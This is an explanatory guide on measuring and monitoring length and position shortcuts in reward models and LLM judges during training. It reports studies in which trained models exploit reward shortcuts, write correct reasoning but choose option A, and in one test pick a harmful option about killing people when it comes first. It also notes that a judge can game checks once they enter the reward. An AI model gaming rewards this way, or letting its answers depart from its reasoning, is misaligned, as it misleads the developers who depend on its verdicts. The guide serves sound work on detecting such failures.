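The table gives the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report on about 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs. The length gaps are calculated from those accuracies. The linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of length. FiMi-RM, the researchers' own method, alternates between fitting the curve that predicts reward from length and training the reward model not to follow that curve.

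| Reward model | All pairs | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, linear penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 20.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 points |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary training | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 points |
| Gemma2-9B, linear penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 27.6 points |
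| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 points |

After ordinary training, the Gemma model did slightly worse than guessing when the better answer was shorter. FiMi-RM removed most of the gap but changed overall accuracy by less than a point in either model, so overall accuracy barely reflected the problem. The linear penalty removed much less of the gap, as expected if the length effect is curved, though a stronger penalty might have done better.

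The small gaps don't prove that the corrected models weigh length correctly. HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. Wu cites an agreement rate of about 63% between the dataset's annotators and its researchers, and the 50 people in Wu's study agreed with the labels only 56% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have good reason to prefer fuller answers.

A separate result suggests that the length preference FiMi-RM removed was largely a shortcut. Each reward model picked the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared the picks with a fixed set of reference answers. With the Qwen model, FiMi-RM's picks were shorter than the ordinary reward model's (543 characters on average against 638) but won more often (76.4% against 73.8%). Gemma showed the same pattern. If the extra length had usually been useful, choosing shorter answers should have lowered the win rate.

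### Balancing and matching lengths

A developer can make length useless on the test set by discarding pairs until the better answer is longer in exactly half of them. A rule based only on which answer is longer then scores 50%. A stricter version keeps only pairs whose answers are nearly equal in length, say within 10%, so length offers almost no cue on any pair. The judge in the worked example would score 70% on the balanced set. If it guesses when the lengths match, it would also score 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 50% = 70% on the matched pairs.

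Balanced pairs show how accurate a judge is when the length rule doesn't help, but the judge may still be using it. Matched pairs, in which both answers are the same length, give the judge little chance to use the rule, but they may be unusual. The two answers often come from similar models and differ less in quality, so accuracy could fall because the pairs are harder rather than because the judge can no longer rely on length.

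Li and colleagues trained and tested reward models for images with the images removed. Accuracy was still 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V, at most 1.7 points below a model given the images. These text-only models had evidently learned shortcuts from the text. To test whether length was one of them, the researchers balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in the test sets. Accuracy fell only slightly, so length explained little of the models' success without images.

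In POVID, the shortcut probably came from how the dataset's creators wrote the rejected answers. They added false details to good answers, which often introduced descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model could learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether it was true of the image. A judge that passes a length test may therefore still rely on other surface cues.

The researchers also generalised the length gap. They split each test set by whether the text-only model was right, then measured the ordinary model's accuracy on both parts. On datasets other than its training set, the ordinary model was on average 39.5 points more accurate where the text-only model was right. The same design would work with a model given only the answers' lengths, which could capture a curved length effect that a split into longer and shorter would miss. This difference can also overstate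 the shortcut, because some pairs may be hard for both models for legitimate reasons.

### Separating length and quality in a regression

A logistic regression can use all the pairs at once and estimate the effects of length, quality and position together:

log-odds of picking the first answer = b₀ + b₁ × L + b₂ × G

L is +1 if the first answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. G is +1 if the gold label marks the first answer as better and −1 if it marks the second. A positive b₀ means the judge tends to pick the answer shown first, and a positive b₁ means it tends to pick the longer answer after allowing for the gold label.

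In the worked example, which has no position bias, the judge picks the better answer with odds of 9 to 1 when it is longer, so b₁ + b₂ = ln 9 = 2.20. When the better answer is shorter, the odds are even, so b₁ − b₂ = 0. Both coefficients are therefore 1.10, so being longer helps an answer as much as being better. For two equally good answers, the model implies that the judge picks the longer one with odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

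That last figure is valid only if the gold label captures every relevant difference in quality, but the label records which answer is better, not by how much. If longer answers tend to win by a wide margin and shorter ones narrowly, an unbiased judge will find it easier to pick the better answer when it is the longer one, and this difference will show up in the regression as a length effect. Replacing G with graded human ratings reduces this problem. Replacing L with the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths also helps, because it treats 20 words against 40 as a bigger contrast than 320 against 340.

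A developer can estimate how much of the judge's preference for length is excessive by fitting the same equation to labels from a second group of annotators, using the first group's labels as G. If the second group's b₁ is 0.4 and the judge's is 1.10, the judge favours length more strongly than people do on the same pairs. This comparison still assumes that the human preference is sound.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a common score for ranking chatbots, uses a similar regression to estimate how a comparison would come out if both answers were the same length. Fein and colleagues warn that an adjustment learned across all prompts may be wrong for individual ones. For example, a judge might favour longer explanations but shorter summaries, and the average coefficient could then be close to zero. Estimating b₁ separately for each type of task can reveal these opposite preferences.

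### Changing the length without changing the content

Editing an answer gives stronger evidence, because the developer can compare two versions of the same answer. Fein and colleagues used questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose answers are easy to check. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then rewrote the correct answer to be longer, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

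| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points | 69.8% |

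DeBERTa couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, and it succeeded with verbose answers because they were long. The other four models were biased against long answers. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to discourage a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. It is reasonable to prefer a concise correct answer to a padded one, but these models often penalized padding so heavily that they scored a wrong answer above a padded correct one.

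The obvious weakness is that the 8-billion-parameter model could have introduced mistakes when rewriting the answers, and the researchers don't describe checking the longer versions. If an answer made wrong by the rewriting beat the incorrect one half the time, about 80% of rewrites would have to be wrong to explain AllenAI-Llama-8B's fall, but 30% would be enough to explain Skywork-Llama-8B's.

The last column helps to answer this question by showing accuracy after a correction. The researchers took the average difference between a reward model's internal states for verbose and concise answers, and removed that component before computing the score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, so most of the rewrites must still have contained what the model needed to recognise them as correct. Skywork-Llama-8B recovered only 2.1 of the 7.5 points it had lost, which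 was not statistically significant, so spoiled rewrites could still explain its drop.

The edit test and the pooled correlation can also give opposite results. On RewardBench2, a benchmark covering many kinds of task, reward rose with length for all five models, with Spearman correlations from 0.27 to 0.61, yet four of them penalised added length in the maths test. Both results can hold if longer answers in RewardBench2 tended to be better or came from prompts with higher scores. The correction greatly reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's bias against verbose answers but raised its pooled correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, so someone relying on the correlation would have concluded that the correction had made the model worse.

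Edits can also shorten answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use fixed rules to remove repetition, summaries and filler from the chosen answer, while leaving the rejected one alone. They then compare the margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, before and after the edit:

margin shift = |margin before − margin after|

flip = 1 if the margin after the edit is below zero, otherwise 0

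Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0, the rejected one 1.2, and a shortened version of the chosen answer 0.9. Shortening changes the margin from 0.8 to −0.3, a shift of 1.1 that flips the preference. The method combines the shifts and flips from several edits, including changes of format and tone, into one sensitivity score for each pair.

For a length test, some of these choices need changing. A developer should keep the sign of the shift, because the absolute value doesn't show whether shortening lowered the score or raised it. The flip formula also counts pairs that the model already had wrong before the edit. Scores from different models have different scales. The average margins that Fein and colleagues report for their five models on RewardBench2 range from 0.005 to 20.2. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the model's margins makes the figures more comparable.

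A larger limitation is that DynaCF edits only chosen answers, and shortens them only when they are much longer than the rejected ones. A preference for length causes errors when it leads the judge to pick a long rejected answer, and DynaCF doesn't test this by shortening those answers. A fuller test would do so and record how often that corrects the judge's mistake.

Automatic checks keep an edit only if its token overlap with the original answer is at least 55% for ordinary answers, 75% for code and 85% for maths. Edited maths and code answers must also keep every number. A 55% threshold still lets an edit delete useful content, which would justify a lower score. Overlap can't detect the loss of a single crucial word such as "not", so a person should read a sample of the edits.

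Liu, Miao and colleagues used the sensitivity scores to give sensitive pairs less weight in training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are less reliable, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. When they instead calculated the scores once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%. An untrained reward model's sensitivity to edits apparently predicted poorly which shortcuts it would learn. Because the edits change format and tone as well as length, the improvement can't be attributed to length alone.

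Another control is to score two longer versions of the same answer, one with 60 words of padding and the other with 60 words that supply a missing step. If the padding raises the score by 0.1 and the missing step raises it by 1.0, the judge is responding mainly to content. If both raise it by 0.8, the judge is rewarding length. A pairwise judge can compare each longer version with the original, in both orders. The result depends on how well the person or model making the edits can tell useful material from padding, which is easier in maths than in open-ended advice.

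### Scoring answers against an unrelated prompt

Another test takes two answers to one prompt and has the judge compare them as replies to an unrelated prompt. Neither answer is relevant, so the extra detail in the longer one no longer helps the user. A judge that still usually prefers the longer answer has a preference that doesn't depend on the question. Over 400 such pairs, a judge with no length preference should pick the longer answer 50% of the time, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

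The idea comes from RRM, a 2024 method for training reward models that Zhao and colleagues describe as data augmentation based on a causal framework. RRM adds answers borrowed from other prompts to the training data and treats a pair of them as a tie, so that training does not reward the model for favouring features unrelated to the prompt.

Because the answers keep their original wording, a faulty rewrite can't affect the result. But an irrelevant answer can still be well written or factually accurate, and longer answers may have more of these qualities. A judge might also treat a long irrelevant answer as worse than a short one, which would hide a preference for length that appears on normal prompts. A clear preference for the longer answer is evidence of a length shortcut, but a rate near 50% doesn't rule one out.

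### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

All these tests require someone to suspect length in advance, and other shortcuts can be hard to anticipate. Scalar reward models can't favour the first of two rival answers, but Fein and colleagues found that their accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list within the question. When GSM8K prompts ended with a sentence listing four possible answers, accuracy differed between correct-first and correct-last lists by 24.3 points for Skywork-Llama-8B and 37.2 points for DeBERTa. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models tended to favour the first over the last. The effect varied greatly by subject, and Skywork-Llama-8B showed none on BigBench, a collection of diverse tasks.

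*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The procedure then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, and repeats the test on held-out data. It also corrects for the number of patterns tested, because testing 1,000 irrelevant patterns at the 5% level would otherwise produce about 50 false discoveries.

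A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without a model relying on it. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that the label is "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. UNMASK first checks whether a classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples where that label is wrong. A language model then edits the pattern out while keeping the meaning, and a second model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label consistently falls after these edits, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier exploits.

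Of ten patterns found in MNLI, the final stage confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data. In a test on film reviews, it confirmed none.

For preference data, the evidence shows only association. Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the discovery and statistical stages to RewardBench2, so the patterns they found show which shortcuts the data could reward, not which ones any reward model has learned. A developer could extend the method by adding a length pattern, such as "at least 1.5 times as long as the other answer", and applying the same edit test to it as to the patterns the search proposes.

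## How do you track a shortcut while the judge is being trained?

Repeating the shortcut test on checkpoints saved during training can show whether a shortcut came from the starting model or from training, which a test of only the finished judge can't. It may also expose the problem early enough to stop the run. The training reward is no substitute, because it rises both when the judge gets better at comparing answers and when it learns a shortcut that fits the training pairs.

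### The monitoring routine

A probe set is a fixed set of labelled pairs, kept out of training, that the judge compares again at every checkpoint.

1. Collect the pairs before training starts, so that the better answer is the longer one in half of them. Leave out any prompt that appears in the training data.
2. Have the starting model judge every pair in both orders, with the instructions and temperature that you will use throughout the run.
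3. Repeat this at every checkpoint, including one saved at the end of each separate stage of training.
4. Log the order gap, position-consistent accuracy and length gap next to the average training reward.

The order gap gives the direction of a position bias but misses biases that cancel out. Position-consistent accuracy, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses to score its trained judges, falls whether or not the biases cancel out. Neither measure detects a judge that always picks the longer answer, so the log should also include the length gap. A count of unreadable verdicts is useful too, because early in training a judge may often fail to answer in the required form, and dropping those pairs would mean comparing checkpoints on different pairs.

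The probe set should contain both pairs of answers that are close in quality and pairs where one answer is clearly better. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which position bias was strongest when the two answers were similar in quality, so a growing bias will probably appear first in the close pairs. If it spreads to the clear-cut pairs, it is overriding quality differences that the judge used to act on.

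The answers should stay the same for the whole run, because replacing one system's answers with another's could change the order gap even if the judge hasn't changed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had four judges compare the answers of 12 systems with those of a fixed baseline. The average advantage from appearing first was 8.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and a maximum of 25. Part of that spread is noise, because the test used only 24 prompts.

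If the judge runs at a temperature above zero, some of its flips are random. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues therefore measure how often a judge repeats its verdict separately from how often the verdict survives a swap. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less random, so the flip rate can fall during training even if position bias hasn't changed. For example, if a judge with no position bias picks the better answer with probability 0.8 at the start and 0.9 later, its flip rate drops from 32% to 18%. The rate of random flips therefore has to be measured again at each checkpoint.

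A running estimate of a judge's position bias should not combine verdicts from different checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues update their estimate as pairs arrive, and it settled at a stable value for each of their three ready-made judges. During training, the same procedure would mix old behaviour with new and be slow to show a shift.

### Why the starting model matters

Ready-made models already contradict themselves when the order changes, on anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. An order gap of 12 points at the tenth checkpoint is therefore no evidence that training taught the judge to favour the first answer. The relevant figure is the change:

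learned change = order gap at the checkpoint − order gap of the starting model

This figure includes every effect of training on the order gap. For example, as the judge makes fewer mistakes, there is less room for a gap in either direction. To isolate the effect of a skewed dataset, a developer can train a second copy of the starting model on the same pairs, with the order of the responses in each pair shuffled, and compare the two copies at the same step. This doubles the compute needed for training, so it is practical mainly for small models or short runs.

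### A shortcut that emerged during training

Mishra and colleagues used this two-copy design with maths problems from GSM8K, which they turned into four-option questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong answers for each question, based on common mistakes. They built two training sets from the same 1,266 questions, one with the position of the correct option shuffled and the other with it always at A. They used GRPO to train ten models on each set, with up to three random seeds. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

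Training had three stages. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. The reward depended on the format and the chosen letter, not on the quality of the reasoning.

The researchers measured how often each model chose A at successive checkpoints, using questions with shuffled options. In the susceptible models, this rate rose rapidly during training. These models first reached 75% at different checkpoints, and the timing and strength of the shift also varied between seeds of the same model. Finding no shortcut in one run is therefore only weak evidence that the next run won't develop one.

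On the final test of 135 shuffled questions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 67% accurate and chose A 33% of the time after shuffled training, but was 26% accurate and chose A 99% of the time after training with the answer always at A. Each figure from a single run has a standard error of at most 4.3 points, so these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

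A simple calculation suggests that Llama 3.1-8B lost little of its mathematical ability. Suppose it picks A regardless of content on a share s of questions and answers the rest as before. The rise in its A rate implies

s = (0.94 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 92%

Its accuracy would then be 0.92 × 25% + 0.08 × 82%, or about 30%, which is close to the measured 31%.

The models' written reasoning also supports this. When asked how much more one juice box cost than another, a biased model correctly calculated 2 dollars (option D) but chose 3 dollars (option A). Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A fixed rule flagged answers where the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini also read the reasoning and judged whether it supported the correct solution. The table gives the average share of test questions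 that each check flagged. "Recovered" refers to the biased models after 200 further training steps on shuffled questions.

| Model | Number check: shuffled | Always A | Recovered | GPT-4.1-mini: shuffled | Always A | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
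| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The two checks gave very different rates of decoupling, especially for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4.1-mini may flag too much, since it found decoupling on 31% of questions for a small Gemma model trained on shuffled options, while the number check found it on 6%. The increase over shuffled training is more informative than either rate alone, and both checks found an increase for these four models.

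Size alone didn't predict which models were susceptible. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy under the same rewards that made Llama 3.1-8B choose A almost every time. The researchers conclude that a developer has to measure susceptibility during training, because the base model's accuracy doesn't reveal it.

### The shortcut outside the training task

The preference for A also appeared on questions unrelated to the training data. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 24% to 32% of the time after shuffled training and 72% to 80% after biased training. With only 50 questions, each run has a standard error of up to 7 points, but the increase is much larger than that.

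The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. The options were worded the same in both orders, so the model was responding to the position or the letter. This test used a single prompt, and among the other models only Qwen2.5-3B showed a noticeable shift, to 26%.

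After 200 steps of recovery training on shuffled questions, some models in both settings behaved almost as if they had never had the biased training, while others still chose A too often. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no less often than before the recovery training. On the question about killing, the same model still chose the harmful option 70% of the time when that option came first. A probe set should include some pairs from outside the training domain, because a judge can appear unbiased on familiar pairs and remain biased on others.

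GRPO may explain part of the slow recovery. If the model chooses A in every output in a group, those outputs all earn the same reward for correctness, and that reward contributes nothing to the update. When a model chooses A 99% of the time on every question, the chance that eight samples all choose A is 0.99⁸, or 92%. At 94%, the chance falls to 61%. As a model gets closer to complete collapse, fewer groups contain a different answer that could correct it. Mishra and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is a reason to stop a run before the model takes the shortcut almost every time.

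### What carries over to judges

These models answered questions rather than comparing answers, and their training data was completely skewed. We therefore can't use the speed of the collapse or the accuracies above to predict what a judge would do on a dataset where the better answer comes first in, say, 70% of pairs.

The training signal is very similar, though. A pairwise judge also writes reasoning, ends with a letter, and earns a reward if the letter matches the label. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat multiple-choice questions and pairwise judging as the same kind of task, a choice from a short list of labels. They note that ordinary GRPO doesn't penalize a model for earning high rewards with one order of the options and failing with another. A judge could probably learn a position shortcut from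 correct labels in the same way.

Decoupling is harder to measure in a judge, because its reasoning rarely ends in a number that a program can check. A developer can have the judge score both answers before giving its verdict, a format Whitehouse and colleagues also tried, and log how often the verdict contradicts the scores. A rise in that rate would suggest that the choice of letter no longer follows from the assessment. A low rate would prove little, because the shortcut could also affect the scores.

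### A first-choice rate that settled at 50%

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Writing-Zero* how a judge's position bias changed during training. Their judge compares pieces of Chinese creative writing and scores each from 0 to 10. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on example judgements by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave the higher score to the first answer about 60% of the time. To remove errors, they kept only the pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples, and the first answer scored higher in half of them.

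After this fine-tuning, the judge favoured the second answer. The verdicts in the training examples were split evenly between the two positions, so they can't have caused this bias. It may have come from the base model or emerged during fine-tuning. Measuring how often the base model chose the first answer would have shown which, but the paper doesn't report that rate.

The researchers then trained the judge with GRPO on pairs in both orders, and how often it chose the first response gradually moved to about 50%. This is encouraging, although opposite biases on different pairs could produce the same rate.

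The training batches may also have excluded the most biased pairs. Jia and colleagues removed prompts on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all correct or all wrong, because those prompts could no longer contribute to the update. If the judge always picks the first answer on some pair, it is always right in one order and always wrong in the other, so the filter removes both versions. If the researchers calculated the first-choice rate after filtering, which they don't specify, the rate would not have shown a firm position bias. By the later stages the filter was discarding over 95% of prompts, which slowed training so much that the researchers had to stop early. A probe set avoids this problem because every pair stays in it.

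Jia and colleagues also tested whether voting improved the judge. With eight votes instead of one, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.2% on 1,036 pairs of creative and cultural writing, and from 54.8% to 57.6% on 831 pairs of everyday writing. Each accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.7 points, so the gains are only modest evidence that voting helps. The paper doesn't state whether the order of the two texts was switched between votes, so the votes may have repeated any remaining position bias.

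### How much variation between batches is chance?

The average first-choice rate settled near 50%, but its variance between batches didn't shrink, so the researchers reweighted the advantages of correct verdicts. When the better answer came first, they multiplied the advantage by the number of verdicts for the second answer, divided by half the batch size. When it came second, they used the number of verdicts for the first answer instead. In a batch of 256 verdicts with 154 for the first answer, correct verdicts for the first answer get a weight of 102/128, or 0.80, and correct verdicts for the second get 154/128, or 1.20. The reweighting visibly reduced the variance.

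Some of that variance was unavoidable. In batches of 256 independent verdicts with a true first-choice rate of 50%, the rate has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so about one batch in 20 will fall outside the range from 44% to 56% by chance. Jia and colleagues expect the variance to approach zero on balanced data, but that would require each batch, not just the whole dataset, to contain equal numbers of pairs with the better answer in each position. In randomly drawn batches, the number of pairs with the better answer first varies by chance, so even a perfect judge's first-choice rate varies.

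The verdicts in a GRPO batch are also not independent, because the judge gives several on each prompt. If it gives m verdicts per prompt, with a correlation of ρ between them, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 16 verdicts on each of 16 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.9, which raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 9.1 points. The paper gives neither the batch size nor this correlation for the judge, so we can't tell from its plots how much of the variation was chance. Reweighting can't reduce the variation below the level that chance produces, so the drop in variance suggests that some of the original variation was a real lean that swung back and forth. However, a single comparison of two runs is weak evidence.

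A developer who monitors batches should first compare the observed variance with the expected variance. If they are about equal, reweighting would only react to noise.

### Rewarding the judge for being right in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues compared three ways of training their J1 judge, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version saw each pair in a single random order, another saw both orders as separate examples, and the third saw both orders but earned a reward only when it was right in both. The table gives the results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The average accuracy and the last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

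| Training | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| One random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, reward only if right in both | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference on this benchmark. With the stricter reward, the share of pairs that the judge got right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, but average accuracy didn't improve. The share it got wrong in both orders (last column) rose by slightly more than half that amount. *J4R*'s training method had a similar side effect.

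The results on JudgeBench, with 350 pairs, show something that position-consistent accuracy leaves out:

| Training | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 42.3% | +25.1 points |
| One random order | 48.3% | 59.4% | −11.1 points |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 63.1% | 51.4% | +11.7 points |
| Both orders, reward only if right in both | 52.3% | 64.6% | −12.3 points |

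If the original order is the same in every row, as the layout of the results implies, the changes of sign mean that the judges favored opposite positions. The stricter reward produced the highest position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, 45.4%, but that judge still favored one position by at least 12 points, and it was the opposite position from the one the starting model favored. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the judge was right only in the original order on about 24 pairs and only in the reversed order on about 67, a split 4.5 standard deviations from even. On PPE Correctness, accuracy in the two orders differed by less than one point for every version, but the original order there was random, so even a strong position preference would have cancelled out.

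Each row comes from one version of the judge, so the swings could be due to randomness in training as much as to the reward. They still show why the log should include the order gap as well as position-consistent accuracy.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so the order of rival answers can't bias it. It scored the better answer higher on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs, well above the pairwise versions' position-consistent accuracy, and gave equal scores on 9.4%. A developer of such a judge can stop logging the order gap but still needs to log the length gap.

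### When the reward includes the check

A measure is less useful as a check once training rewards it, because the judge may improve the number in a way the developer didn't intend. J1's stricter reward is an example. The table gives the expected reward for three ways of choosing when the judge can't tell which answer in a pair is better and the longer answer is better half the time.

| Rule | Ordinary reward per verdict | Reward only if right in both orders |
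|---|---|---|
| Guess each time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always pick the first answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The stricter reward removes the incentive to go by position, as intended. But a judge that goes by length earns twice the reward of one that guesses, even when length has nothing to do with quality. Any other fixed rule that ignores order, such as preferring the answer with more headings, would earn the same. We don't know whether J1 learned such a rule, because the comparison of its training methods covers only accuracy and consistency. A rise in position-consistent accuracy after training with this reward is a good sign only if the length gap hasn't grown.

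Zheng and colleagues reward consistency even when the verdicts are wrong. In their method, each verdict earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. It also earns λ if it agrees with a paired verdict in the other order and loses λ if it doesn't, where λ is a number that the developer chooses. Leaving aside small rewards for length and format, the average reward per verdict is

right in both orders: 1 + λ

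wrong in both orders: −1 + λ

right in one order only: −λ

If λ is greater than 0.5, a judge gets more reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. The researchers report that their method substantially reduced the dependence on order while maintaining overall performance, so this incentive doesn't necessarily dominate. But agreement between orders isn't independent evidence that a judge trained this way is sound. The same applies to *ConsistRM*, which rewards a judge for agreeing with its own votes.

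A practical answer is to keep some measures out of the reward. If training rewards consistency, the length gap and the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders remain informative. If training penalises length, the edit tests from the previous section can replace the length gap.

### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

A measure used to select a checkpoint is also no longer an independent test of that checkpoint. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their models by overall accuracy on RewardBench with each pair in a single random order, which doesn't reveal an order gap. On about 3,000 pairs, an accuracy of 86% also has a standard error of 0.6 points, so small differences between checkpoints are mostly noise. The 8-billion-parameter judge in their main results was trained on both orders with the ordinary reward, although the version with the stricter reward had higher position-consistent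 accuracy on both benchmarks above.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which trains models to resist misleading cues, selects the checkpoint at which the training reward levels off, around step 110 of 200 for Qwen3-4B and step 70 for Qwen3-1.7B. It reports accuracy separately for correct answers in the first and second positions, which makes a position bias visible. But the gap between those two accuracies may still be changing when the reward levels off. Accuracy in a fixed order is an even worse criterion for choosing a checkpoint, because in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* it peaked at the most biased checkpoint.

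If a developer selects the checkpoint with the smallest measured order gap, that measurement tends to understate the checkpoint's true gap. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true order gap of 5 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The smallest of the 20 measurements will average about 1.3 points. Measurements on one probe set share some of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. To get an accurate final figure, the developer should run the chosen checkpoint once on a separate set of pairs.

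### An illustrative alarm rule

The example below uses invented numbers to show how a developer could decide when to stop a run. The probe set has 1,000 pairs, and the longer answer is better in half of them. The judge compares each pair in both orders at 20 checkpoints, which takes 2,000 judgements per checkpoint.

Testing repeatedly makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to allow for this, and divides the 5% by the number of tests. Three measures at 20 checkpoints make 60 tests, so the level for each is 0.083%, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.34 standard errors. The tests aren't independent, because they use the same pairs and the same starting model, so the true risk of any false alarm is below 5%.

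For the order gap, give each pair a value g of +1 if the judge picked the first position both times, −1 if it picked the second both times, and 0 if it picked the same answer. The average of g is the order gap. Then let d be a pair's value at the checkpoint minus its value at the start:

SE(change) = standard deviation of d / √(number of pairs)

At the start, the judge picks the first position in both orders on 110 pairs and the second position in both orders on 90. The exact test in the software from *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* gives a p-value of about 0.18 for these counts, so the starting model has no clear preference for either position. At checkpoint 12, the counts are 190 and 70. Position-consistent accuracy has also fallen, because the judge now gets 60 more pairs right in both orders but no longer does so on 95 others.

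| Measure | Start | Checkpoint 12 | Change | Standard error of change | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order gap | 2.0 points | 12.0 points | +10.0 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Position-consistent accuracy | 62.0% | 58.5% | −3.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Length gap | 4.0 points | 5.0 points | +1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

The standard errors for the two gaps are calculated as if a pair's results at the start and at checkpoint 12 were unrelated. In practice, the judge tends to have trouble with the same pairs both times, so the true standard errors are smaller.

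Under this rule, a change of more than 3.34 standard errors stops the run, and a change of between 2 and 3.34 leads to a retest on fresh pairs held in reserve. Here the change in the order gap is large enough to stop the run. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval is 5.9 to 14.1 points, or 3.0 to 17.0 after allowing for all 60 tests. The change in position-consistent accuracy alone would only have led to a retest.

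The training reward would have made the judge appear to improve. If the better answer comes first in 90% of the training pairs, and the judge performs on them as it does on the probe set, its average reward rises from 0.728 to 0.763, while its average accuracy over both orders falls from 72.0% to 71.5%.

With 1,000 pairs, the rule has an 80% chance of catching a change in the order gap of about 8.8 points at a given checkpoint. It would catch a 5-point change only about one time in six, although a change that persists may be caught at later checkpoints. Catching a 5-point change 80% of the time would take about 3,100 pairs. More pairs can't remove the variation between random seeds, which Mishra and colleagues found in their models' behavior. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

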